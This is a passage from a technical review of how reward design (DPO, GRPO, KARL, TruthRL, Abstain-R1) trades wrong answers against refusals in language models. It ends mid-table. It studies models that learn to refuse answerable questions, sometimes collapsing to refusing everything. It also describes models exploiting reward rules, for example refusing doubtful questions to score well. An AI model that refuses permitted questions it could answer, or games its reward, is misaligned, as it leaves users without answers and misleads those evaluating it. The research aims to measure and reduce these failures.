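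The model before reinforcement learning scored only 0.22 on ordinary tasks and hallucinated on 34.8% of the tests without tools. Going back to it would remove 2.4 percentage points of hallucination for each 0.01 of score lost, compared with 3.1 for DPO. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, but one DPO run is too little evidence for that. A larger share of pairs in which tools were available might have preserved more of the score.

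### What each kind of pair contributes

Retrieval systems offer the most detailed evidence about which pairs matter. Such a system gives the model passages from a search, so it can answer from the passages, from memory or from both. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) uses DPO in this setting under the name Trust-Align. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, built different pairs for four groups of questions:

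| Who has the answer | Better reply | Worse replies |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Model only | Correct answer | Refusal, wrong answer |
| Passages only | Correct answer | Refusal, wrong answers |
| Neither | Refusal | Wrong answers, correct answer |

In the last row, Sun and colleagues ranked the correct answer below a refusal because they did not want to encourage unsupported guesses that happen to be right.

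The researchers started with a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned to cope with misleading passages but never refused. They trained it using DPO, a supervised term and a smaller task in which the model predicted the question's group. They then removed one part at a time. The rates below are calculated from their published recall and precision. Correct answers to questions in the "neither" group count as wrong.

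| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2 | 53.8 | 0 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 22.1 | 36.0 |
| No DPO loss | 25.5 | 12.1 | 62.3 |
| No supervised loss | 35.9 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| No "model and passages" group | 35.9 | 25.0 | 39.1 |
| No "model only" group | 35.1 | 17.1 | 47.8 |
| No "passages only" group | 38.5 | 25.9 | 35.6 |
| No "neither" group | 48.2 | 51.8 | 0 |
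| No pairs with wrong answers | 45.1 | 38.7 | 16.2 |

The row without the DPO loss tests preference training more fairly than the Llama-2 comparison does, because the questions and labels stayed the same. Adding the DPO loss recovered 16.4 points of correct answers and added 10.0 points of wrong ones, or 0.61 wrong answers for each correct answer recovered. Going back to the starting model would have added 2.0 wrong answers for each correct one recovered.

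DPO without the supervised loss almost eliminated refusals and left the model less accurate than before training. Cheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure.

The "model and passages" group contains only pairs that rank a correct answer above a refusal. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and raised refusals by 3.1 points. These pairs therefore seem to prevent wrongful refusals, but they must also have another effect, because wrong answers rose by 2.9 points. Removing the group also removed correct answers that the supervised loss trains the model to imitate. Leaving out the "model only" group raised refusals the most, probably because the model then had no examples of questions it should answer despite useless passages.

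Without the "neither" group, no pair ranked a refusal above anything, and the model never refused. Keeping that group but removing every pair with a wrong answer recovered 3.2 points of accuracy and added 5.3 wrong answers for each answer recovered. This removed both the pairs ranking a refusal above a wrong answer and the pairs ranking a correct answer above a wrong one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the second kind adds. Cheng and colleagues recovered many answers without using pairs of the second kind.

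### Pairs collected once and pairs refreshed during training

DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs, which become less useful as the model changes. Suppose the probability of the correct answer in the earlier example rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and that of the refusal falls from 0.6 to 0.006. The model will now almost never refuse that question, but with β = 0.1 the pair's weight in the next update is still 72% of what it was at the start. The pairs also don't include any new mistakes the model has begun to make, and their labels can go out of date, as they can in supervised tuning.

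One remedy, iterative DPO, is to sample new replies from the current model and rebuild the pairs after each round. Online methods such as GRPO score new replies throughout training. Wei and colleagues compared DPO, iterative DPO and GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents, using a ternary reward for GRPO. The table shows their results averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
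|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| DPO | 41.0 | 51.1 | 7.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 7.0 |
| Round 2 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 8.7 |
| Round 3 | 44.3 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Round 4 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 16.4 |
| GRPO | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Refreshing the pairs helped for three rounds, but a fourth round undid much of the improvement. Iterative DPO therefore requires testing the model after every round and keeping the best version. GRPO matched the third round's accuracy with a wrong-answer rate 12.9 points lower.

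Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to online learning, but their DPO pairs also differed from the recipe above. For questions the model never got right in 256 attempts, the pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. For all other questions, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. No pair ranked a correct answer above a refusal, so the DPO data did not directly discourage wrongful refusals. GRPO does make that comparison, because a refusal scores below any correct answer in the same group.

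The lenient cutoff probably also limited how much the model could learn to refuse through DPO. A question with one correct reply in 256 produced no pair that ranked the refusal higher, whereas GRPO would reward refusing such a question in nearly every group.

Online training was not clearly better than offline training in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. PPO, which trains on fresh replies, answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly than DPO but more Natural Questions. But its reward model was trained on pairs collected only once, so its scores could have become less accurate as the replies changed. A fairer test of online training would give iterative DPO all three kinds of pair, rebuild the pairs every round, and compare iterative DPO with GRPO on the same number of sampled replies.

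## Reinforcement learning with a fixed score for refusing

GRPO needs a score for every refusal, but it doesn't need preference pairs. Developers can give all refusals the same score, or penalize only refusals of questions that have an answer. Two 2026 studies tried several scores, retraining the model for each one. Penalizing refusals recovered many answers in one study but mostly added wrong answers in the other.

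### Penalizing refusals of answerable questions

The most direct test is Abstain-R1, which Liang and colleagues released in April 2026 and published in the Findings of the ACL conference in July. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples that another model had written, some ending in an answer and some in a refusal. They then trained the model with GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Refusing an answerable problem scored 0, −0.5 or −1, while a wrong answer always scored 0.

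The table shows results on their own test of about 2,900 questions, roughly half of them answerable. Wrong answers are what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals.

| Training | Answerable: correct (%) | Answerable: wrong (%) | Answerable: refused (%) | Unanswerable: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Supervised only | 55.4 | 27.3 | 17.3 | 51.9 |
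| GRPO, penalty 0 | 46.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| GRPO, penalty −0.5 | 57.1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| GRPO, penalty −1 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Without a penalty for refusing, GRPO doubled the supervised model's wrongful refusals and lowered its accuracy by 9.3 points. A penalty of −1 prevented most of this. Compared with no penalty, it raised correct answers by 11.1 points and wrong answers by 4.7, or 0.42 more wrong answers for each additional correct one. Going back to the untrained model would have added 5.4.

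The additional answers lowered accuracy only slightly because the model trained without a penalty had been refusing questions that were about as hard for it as the ones it answered. Assuming the other answers stayed the same, the model trained with the penalty got 70% of the newly attempted questions right, compared with 72% of those already being answered.

The figure of 0.42 excludes unanswerable questions, on which correct refusals fell by 14.3 points. If each lost refusal became an invented answer, the overall ratio is 0.57 wrong answers per recovered answer when 10% of users' questions are unanswerable, 0.98 when 30% are, and 1.7 when half are. A developer who expects few unanswerable questions therefore has a better reason to use the penalty than the test results alone suggest.

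The penalty of −0.5 did worse than −1 on most measures, with more wrongful refusals and fewer correct refusals. But the model trained with −1 answered 2.3 points more of the answerable questions wrongly and only 0.1 points more correctly. Its higher rate of correct refusals is also unexpected, because a stronger penalty should make a model refuse fewer unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so part of the difference between the two penalties may be chance.

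Training without the unanswerable questions removed nearly all wrongful refusals and gave the highest accuracy, 67.5%. Refusing never earned a reward in that run, and the model almost stopped refusing, even when a question had no answer. The run's accuracy is a rough ceiling on how many questions the model could answer. GRPO without a penalty fell 21.4 points short of that ceiling, and the penalty of −1 closed about half of the gap.

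### Recovery outside the training subject

The final model still refused slightly more answerable questions than the untrained one (20.4% against 18.8%), but the change varied by subject. On mathematics problems, the only ones where GRPO had penalized refusals, wrongful refusals fell from 4.5% to 0.4% and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 71.2%. On questions of world knowledge, wrongful refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0% and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.0%. Wrongful refusals also rose in fact-checking, medicine, ethics and reading comprehension.

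Mathematics made up about a third of the answerable questions. On the rest, accuracy hardly changed, going from 49.9% before training to 50.6% after, while wrongful refusals rose from about 26% to 30%. Nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from mathematics, the subject used in reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues give no results by subject for the runs with weaker penalties, so the penalty may still have reduced wrongful refusals in other subjects compared with those runs.

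*Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (Rajapakse and de Rijke, 2026) found a similar split in retrieval systems. The study trained Llama-3.2-3B on BeerQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, and on an unanswerable version of each question made by swapping the useful documents for irrelevant ones. A correct answer, or a refusal when the evidence was missing, earned a bonus. Every other reply lost the same amount, so a wrongful refusal scored no better than a wrong answer. The penalty grew from 3 to 7 points during training.

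They compared ordinary PPO with a version that added a reward for relevance. A separate ranking model scored how relevant the model's written reasoning was to the question, and the reward was

relevance of the reasoning − relevance of the most relevant single document.

The model earned a positive reward only if it combined evidence into something more useful than any one document. The table gives averages over four datasets.

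| Training | Correct answers, evidence present (%) | Wrongful refusals, evidence present (%) | Correct refusals, evidence missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 9.9 | 62.7 |
| PPO | 48.5 | 35.9 | 94.6 |
| PPO with relevance reward | 54.4 | 28.2 | 90.3 |

The relevance reward raised accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered wrongful refusals by 7.7 points, while correct refusals fell by 4.3 points. Even with this reward, the model wrongly refused nearly three times as often as before training. The rate of wrongful refusals rose only from 7.5% to 8.8% on BeerQA itself, but from 9.2% to 54.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps.

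The study's figures aren't enough to count the added wrong answers reliably. On StrategyQA with distracting documents, the relevance-trained model's accuracy and wrongful refusal rate add up to 120%, so they can't be percentages of the same set of replies.

Both studies trained a model to refuse when a problem or a set of documents lacked information needed to answer. With a penalty tied to one kind of material, the model seems to learn to judge when that material is sufficient, but also to refuse more often on other material, where it hasn't practiced making that judgment. The obvious remedy is to train on answerable questions from every subject where the model will be used, though neither study tested this.

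### What TruthRL recovered with a neutral score

Wei and colleagues designed TruthRL without labels, so the scores of 1, 0 and −1 described earlier apply to every question. They trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other question-answering benchmarks. They presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026.

The table gives average accuracy and then the hallucination rate, in percent. In the row with a refusal score of −1, refusals and wrong answers received the same score.

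| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | Llama-3.1-8B, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 22.7 / 61.4 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| GRPO, refusal −1 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| GRPO, refusal 0 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

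The results from memory matter most here because that is where refusal-aware tuning reduced accuracy. With a refusal score of 0, Llama-3.1-8B answered 11.1 percentage points more of the questions correctly than after refusal-aware tuning, and its hallucination rate was 13.0 points lower. It recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to that tuning. Qwen2.5-7B recovered about two-thirds of its lost accuracy, with 0.18 additional wrong answers for each correct answer recovered, compared with 3.9 when going back to the untuned model.

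GRPO training for these models started from the original versions, so the results compare two ways of teaching refusal. They do not show that GRPO can repair a model that supervised tuning has already made too cautious.

Models trained with a refusal score of −1 almost never refused, so their results can be used to estimate wrongful refusals, which Wei and colleagues did not measure directly. These models attempted many more questions than those trained with a score of 0, but got only 12% to 22% of the additional questions right. Most of TruthRL's refusals were therefore on questions that the model would probably have got wrong.

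TruthRL did better than refusal-aware tuning on the CRAG questions that name two candidate answers, where lucky guesses make that method's labels least reliable. TruthRL answered 68.9% of these questions correctly and 16.5% incorrectly, compared with 50.5% and 43.7% after refusal-aware tuning.

TruthRL's effect on accuracy differed even between models of the same size. On CRAG with documents, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 45.1% to 38.1% and its wrong answers from 45.4% to 16.2%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 48.9%, and its wrong answers fell from 45.1% to 21.5%. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.2%, and its wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2%.

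### Why a penalty on every refusal became expensive

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with refusal scores of 0.5 and −0.5. They report "truthfulness" (accuracy minus the hallucination rate), so adding the hallucination rate gives the accuracy. The table shows the results on CRAG with documents, and its last column compares each row with the one above.

| Score for a refusal | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Extra wrong per extra correct answer |
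|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 0.59 |
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

Lowering the score for refusing from 0.5 to 0 raised accuracy by 6.1 points and errors by 3.6 points. Lowering it further to −0.5 raised accuracy by only 1.1 points but errors by 7.5 points.

Each reduction in the score for refusing adds more wrong answers per correct answer than the last, because the model attempts questions it is less likely to get right. At a score of 0.5, a well-trained model should refuse any question it has less than a 75% chance of getting right, so it refuses many that it would usually answer correctly. When the score dropped to 0, the model attempted another 9.7% of the test and got about 63% of those questions right. It then refused few questions that it would usually answer correctly. After the next reduction,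 it attempted another 8.6% of the test and got only about 13% of those questions right.

That 13% is lower than the answering threshold predicts, because with a refusal score of −0.5 the model should attempt only questions it has at least a 25% chance of getting right. The model trained with that penalty also does worse under its own scoring rule. When a refusal scores −0.5, it gets 23.1 points per 100 questions, while the model trained with a refusal score of 0 gets 25.2. The weight an evaluator gives to errors therefore doesn't fully explain the loss. Either training with the penalty went less well, or the difference is chance.

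Whether a neutral score for refusing is better than a score of 0.5 depends on how the evaluator values refusals. The truthfulness score counts a refusal as 0, as the neutral reward does. If a refusal is instead worth half a point, the model trained with a score of 0.5 gets 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with the neutral reward.

### When changing the score has no effect

A later study found that the same three scores had almost no effect. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used TruthRL to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of three datasets. The models answered from memory. The following averages over the nine combinations are calculated from the study's figures for the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were wrong.

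| Score for a refusal | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 41.5 | 13.9 | 44.6 |
| 0 | 42.2 | 13.7 | 44.2 |
| −0.5 | 41.7 | 13.7 | 44.6 |

In eight of the nine combinations, the refusal rate varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, the refusal rate rose from 54.5% to 61.8% as the score for refusing fell.

A further test with Qwen2.5-7B used scores for refusing as low as −1. At −1, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, it refused far more questions, although a well-trained model should then refuse only those it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. Raising the score further made little difference.

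The way GRPO standardizes scores can explain such a jump. Suppose a group has four refusals and four wrong answers. If refusals score 0 and wrong answers −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each refusal has an advantage of +1. If refusals score −0.9 instead, the mean is −0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantage is still +1. Because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, training pushes toward refusing just as hard at −0.9 as at 0, and stops doing so only when the two scores are equal.

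The exact refusal score matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. *KARL* (2026) found that groups without correct answers dominate what a model learns about refusing, and that fixed ternary scores can make it refuse permanently. Models given documents to read may produce more groups with all three kinds of reply, which could be why Wei and colleagues saw a larger effect, but neither study tested this.

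Leaving out the division should give the refusal score more influence. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on grade-school mathematics, with a fixed reward for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Under their rule, the refusal reward should stay below the reward for a correct answer multiplied by the model's average success rate, which was 70.1% at the start. With 1 point for a correct answer, the limit was about 0.7. In every run below this limit, the model still answered more than 20% of the problems at the end of training. But the average doesn't show which problems the model will refuse, so a run can stay below the limit and the model can still learn to refuse problems it could have answered.

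Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend not training the model to decide when to refuse. They score refusals and wrong answers equally at −1, so that the model learns only to answer well. A small classifier then uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and withholds the answer if the estimate falls below an adjustable threshold. At the same refusal rates as TruthRL, the error rate among the answers given was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons, and 1.5 points lower on average. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models. The stronger argument for the classifier is that developers can change the threshold without retraining the model.

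### How the starting model changes the result

The same refusal score can also produce very different models depending on the model's earlier training. Before GRPO, Jha and colleagues gave Granite-3.3-2B one of two kinds of supervised training. They replaced the answers with "I don't know" either for a random 30% of the questions or only for questions the model had got wrong, as in refusal-aware tuning. The table shows the results on MedMCQA after GRPO with a refusal score of 0.

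| Training before GRPO | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 78 |
| Random refusals | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| Refusals of questions it got wrong | 47 | 46 | 7 |

After refusal-aware tuning, the model's refusal rate stayed between 4% and 8% for every refusal score from −0.5 to 0.1, and its accuracy stayed between 46% and 48%. Without that tuning, the same model's refusal rate rose from 0% at a score of −0.5 to 78% at 0. A developer therefore cannot assume that a refusal score that worked for one starting model will work for another.

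On open-ended mathematics problems, the model trained with refusal-aware tuning did respond to the score, and the results show how far a penalty can reduce its excessive refusals.

| Score for a refusal | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Extra wrong per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 96.1 | |
| −0.25 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 81.2 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 1.9 |
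| −0.8 | 32.4 | 60.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| −0.95 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 5.4 | Accuracy fell |

As in TruthRL, each further reduction in refusals added more wrong answers. Even when the model had nearly stopped refusing, it got no more than 32.4% of the problems right. The same model without refusal-aware tuning got 66.0% right after GRPO and 34.0% wrong, with no refusals. At a refusal score of −0.5, the tuned model gave about as many wrong answers but only a third as many correct ones.

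The penalty removed the refusals but did not restore the ability to solve the problems. The supervised training had apparently damaged that ability too, much as ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Before raising the penalty on a model that refuses too much, it helps to force the model to answer a sample of the questions it refused. If most of its answers are wrong, a stronger penalty will mainly add errors.

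### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Abstain-R1 gained from a penalty applied only to answerable questions, and TruthRL lost from one applied to all questions. The results look much more alike when each change in the score is judged by the questions it made the model attempt, so the difference may not be due to the labels marking which questions are answerable. For Abstain-R1, the table covers only answerable questions. The last column assumes that the model's other answers stayed the same.

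| Change in the refusal score | Questions newly attempted (points) | Share of them correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1, 0 to −0.5 | 13.4 | 82 |
| Abstain-R1, −0.5 to −1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| TruthRL, +0.5 to 0 | 9.7 | 63 |
| TruthRL, 0 to −0.5 | 8.6 | 13 |

In both studies, the first reduction in the score for refusing recovered mostly correct answers and the next one mostly added errors, although the studies started from different scores. A score of 0 was generous in Abstain-R1, because refusing an answerable question scored no lower than answering it wrongly, and refusing an unanswerable one earned up to 1. That makes it more comparable to TruthRL's score of 0.5 than to TruthRL's score of 0. By the time TruthRL lowered its score to 0, it had already recovered the mostly correct answers that Abstain-R1 recovered only by penalizing refusals.

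Wei and colleagues also tested the labels more directly, using their one-in-256 rule, which counts a question as known if at least one of 256 answers is correct. For unknown questions, a refusal scored 1 and anything else −1. For known questions, a correct answer scored 1, and refusals and wrong answers both scored −1. On CRAG with documents, Llama-3.1-8B then got 58.0% right and 30.6% wrong. Compared with a neutral refusal score and no labels, that is 1.4 points more correct answers and 11.2 points more wrong ones, or 8.0 extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. Applying the penalty by label therefore did not solve the problem in this setting. One likely reason is the lenient cutoff, since a question answered correctly once by luck counted as known, and refusing it scored the same as a wrong answer.

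The labels in Abstain-R1 are also easier to learn, because they depend on the text of the problem, such as whether a number is missing, rather than on what a particular model knows, which a question's wording doesn't show. The prompts reflect this difference. Liang and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" if it found a question unanswerable, whereas Wei and colleagues told it to do so if it was uncertain or didn't know the answer.

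The experiments differ in several other ways that could affect the results:

- Liang and colleagues taught the model to refuse before GRPO. TruthRL started from the ordinary chat model.
- Abstain-R1 has 3 billion parameters, and the TruthRL model in the comparison has 8 billion. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-3B, but on different tasks.
- A program checked the mathematics answers during the training of Abstain-R1. A 70-billion-parameter language model graded TruthRL's answers.
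- Liang and colleagues reported answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so the errors that the penalty caused on unanswerable questions don't appear in its accuracy figures.

When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple text-matching rule, the model trained with TruthRL got no questions right and refused about 96% of them. If a rule rejects correct answers, even a correct answer can lose 1 point, so refusing for 0 points is better. The reward in Abstain-R1 would not have failed this way on answerable problems, because a rejected answer scored 0 and a refusal −1.

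The KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version, can matter as much as the refusal score. The two studies both give it a small weight of 0.001. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a refusal scored 1, the same as a correct answer, and a wrong answer scored 0. Refusing everything would therefore earn the full reward, and the system of Godin and colleagues did refuse everything when refusals and correct answers scored the same. Yet with a moderate KL penalty, accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value. Among the PopQA questions the model still answered, the share it got right rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The easiest way to earn the reward without changing much was to keep the confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with refusals.

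## Training collapse and rewards that follow the model's current knowledge

Reinforcement learning can drive a model's refusal rate to 0% or 100%, and both extremes are hard to leave. GRPO learns only from differences among the model's own replies, so it cannot reinforce a kind of reply that no longer appears. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid both extremes by tying a refusal's score to how well the model does on each question.

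### When refusals disappear

The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. *KARL* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on Natural Questions, with no documents to consult. Before training, the model refused 6.0% of the test questions. Refusals fell to zero early in training while accuracy kept rising, and the final model got 56.3% of the questions right and 43.7% wrong.

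Changing the reward later did not bring the refusals back. In one run, the researchers switched halfway through to a reward that gives credit for refusing questions the model cannot answer. The model still never refused, and it finished with 55.5% of its answers right and 44.5% wrong. The second half of such a run produces about 77,000 replies, eight for each of 9,600 questions. A model that refuses once in a million replies will probably not refuse in any of them, so the new reward has no refusals to reinforce.

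### When refusals take over

The ternary reward used in TruthRL can instead make a model refuse too often. To find out why, KARL sampled eight replies per question from Llama and Qwen models before training them. It examined the groups that mixed refusals with other replies, because only those could affect refusals. Most of these groups contained only refusals and wrong answers, so training on them reinforces refusing.

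Refusing may well be the right response to those particular questions, but the model also starts refusing other questions before it has learned to answer them better. With the ternary reward, accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes tested. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon refused everything, so every reply scored the same and learning stopped.

### Why the habit spreads to known questions

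*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this collapse mathematically. In one example, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the model has more than an 82% chance of being right. Half of the questions are easy, and the model gets them right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 20% of the time. The expected reward for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on an easy question and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 on a hard one.

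The same parameters affect how the model handles easy and hard questions, so it can't adjust its behavior on each question separately. If it could, it would learn to answer the easy half and refuse the hard half. Answering a hard question loses more than seven times the reward that answering an easy one gains, so early training pushes the model toward refusing in general.

Once the model refuses nearly everything, the easy questions can hardly pull it back. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training then changes the log-odds of answering in proportion to

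a(1 − a) × [average score for answering − β(current log-odds − starting log-odds)].

The second term in the brackets is the KL penalty's pull toward the starting model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both terms, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. When the model rarely answers, the reward for answering therefore has little effect, and the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against drift, does little to bring the model back.

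Meanwhile, the average training reward rises from below zero toward zero, because refusing every question scores 0. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between this reward and zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watches only the reward curve will see steady improvement while the model stops answering questions.

The researchers confirmed the collapse on real models, using factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They restricted the model's first token to one meaning "answer" or one meaning "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly. In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 test questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B usually got right fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right.

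A control run shows that the pressure to refuse came from the hard questions. With only their reward signal removed, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. Qwen2.5-7B, tested in a single run, also collapsed within ten steps. It began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps, but a complete KARL run takes only about 150 steps at a batch size of 128.

GRPO's scaling removes information about how far apart two scores are, so it also distorts the penalty for wrong answers. In a group with seven refusals and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model therefore learns as if the penalty were always 1, which gives an answering threshold of 0.5. A developer who chooses a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of 0.82 will still train the model to answer questions it gets right only 50%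 to 82% of the time.

Discarding groups of identical replies and sampling new ones, a common way to make training more efficient, doesn't help. The discarded groups wouldn't have changed the model, so the average push toward refusing per sampled reply stays the same.

### Training confidence instead of refusals

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Refusals come in only when the model is in use, by withholding answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. The training score is

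α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − c)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability q, the average push on c is 2(q − c). A model that reports no confidence in an answer with a 90% chance of being right gets a strong push of 1.8, so this training has no dead end like the one for refusals.

The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. Without the correctness term, a model that is right 20% of the time and reports 20% confidence scores 0.84 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence scores 1. A model could then raise its score by becoming less accurate. With α = 2, the first model scores 1.24 and the second still scores 1.

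In three runs with the 1.5B model, its answer rate at the threshold on questions it usually gets right rose from 47% to about 80%. A single 7B run reached 98%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations with a simple linear classifier, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state it in words. Based on their TruthRL experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly recommended a separate classifier over trained refusals.

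### How large a penalty the model can bear

Bottman and Oblomkov looked for the penalty at which training collapses. In their grade-school mathematics experiments, the model started at 70.1% accuracy. A correct answer earned 1 point and a refusal earned 0, so answering every question would average 0 points, the same as refusing every question, if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at four multiples of that value.

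| Penalty for a wrong answer | Multiple of 2.34 | Answering threshold | Test problems refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1 and 3 (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 9.4 | 4 | 0.90 | 99 or more (two runs) |

At four times the break-even penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. A model maximizing its score would have kept answering most of those. Smaller penalties produced almost no selective refusal either. At a penalty of 2.9, the model refused only 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times in eight, although their solve rates were all below the threshold at that penalty. Refusals went from rare to universal, with little sign of a setting at which the model refused only its hard problems.

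The run at 2.9 did not collapse because the model improved quickly enough. The accuracy of its answers on training problems passed the required 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering. At 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering in both.

The KARL results fit this account. Under the ternary reward, a model that answers everything breaks even at 50% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B reached 56.3% accuracy on Natural Questions with the reward that ignores refusals, and it refused 53.6% of the questions with the ternary reward. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 37.0% and refused 83.0%.

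These results suggest raising accuracy first and only then penalizing errors heavily. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic puzzles, where a model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed, or try to get a larger reward by demonstrating, in a checkable way, that it didn't. Models trained from the start with rewards that discouraged attempting a demonstration gave the honest verdict, that the conclusion didn't follow, on 20% to 47% of the puzzles where that was correct. Models trained first with more generous rewards ended at 78% to 82%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on refusals, but KARL does something similar.

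### KARL step by step

KARL labels each question again whenever it comes up in training, so its labels do not go out of date like those fixed beforehand. It works as follows:

1. Sample eight replies to a question from the current model. Detect refusals by their wording, and have a 70-billion-parameter model grade the other replies against the reference answer.
2. If at least one reply is correct, count the question as solvable. A correct answer then scores 1, and refusals and wrong answers both score −1.
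3. If no reply is correct, a refusal scores 1 and a wrong answer −1.
4. In stage one, which is the first half of training, use these scores for only half of the questions. For the other half, use the binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.
5. In stage two, use the scores from steps 2 and 3 for all questions.

The binary reward in stage one protects against refusals spreading. If a group has only refusals and wrong answers, they all score 0, so the group has no effect on training. Because of the other half of the questions, the model still refuses sometimes when stage two begins.

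Detecting refusals by their wording also removes an incentive to give vague replies. When the grading model had to recognize refusals as well, training encouraged such replies because they could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't.

### KARL's results

The researchers trained the models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. The other three tests in the table, including the biomedical set BioASQ, were new to the models. Each middle column gives accuracy and then the hallucination rate, in percent. The remaining columns compare three ways of getting more answers than the model trained with the ternary reward gives: using KARL, going back to the untrained model, and switching to the model trained with the binary reward, which never refuses. For each, they show the number of extra wrong answers per extra correct one.

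| Model and test | Prompt only | Ternary | KARL | Cost, KARL | Cost, untrained | Cost, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 0.67 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
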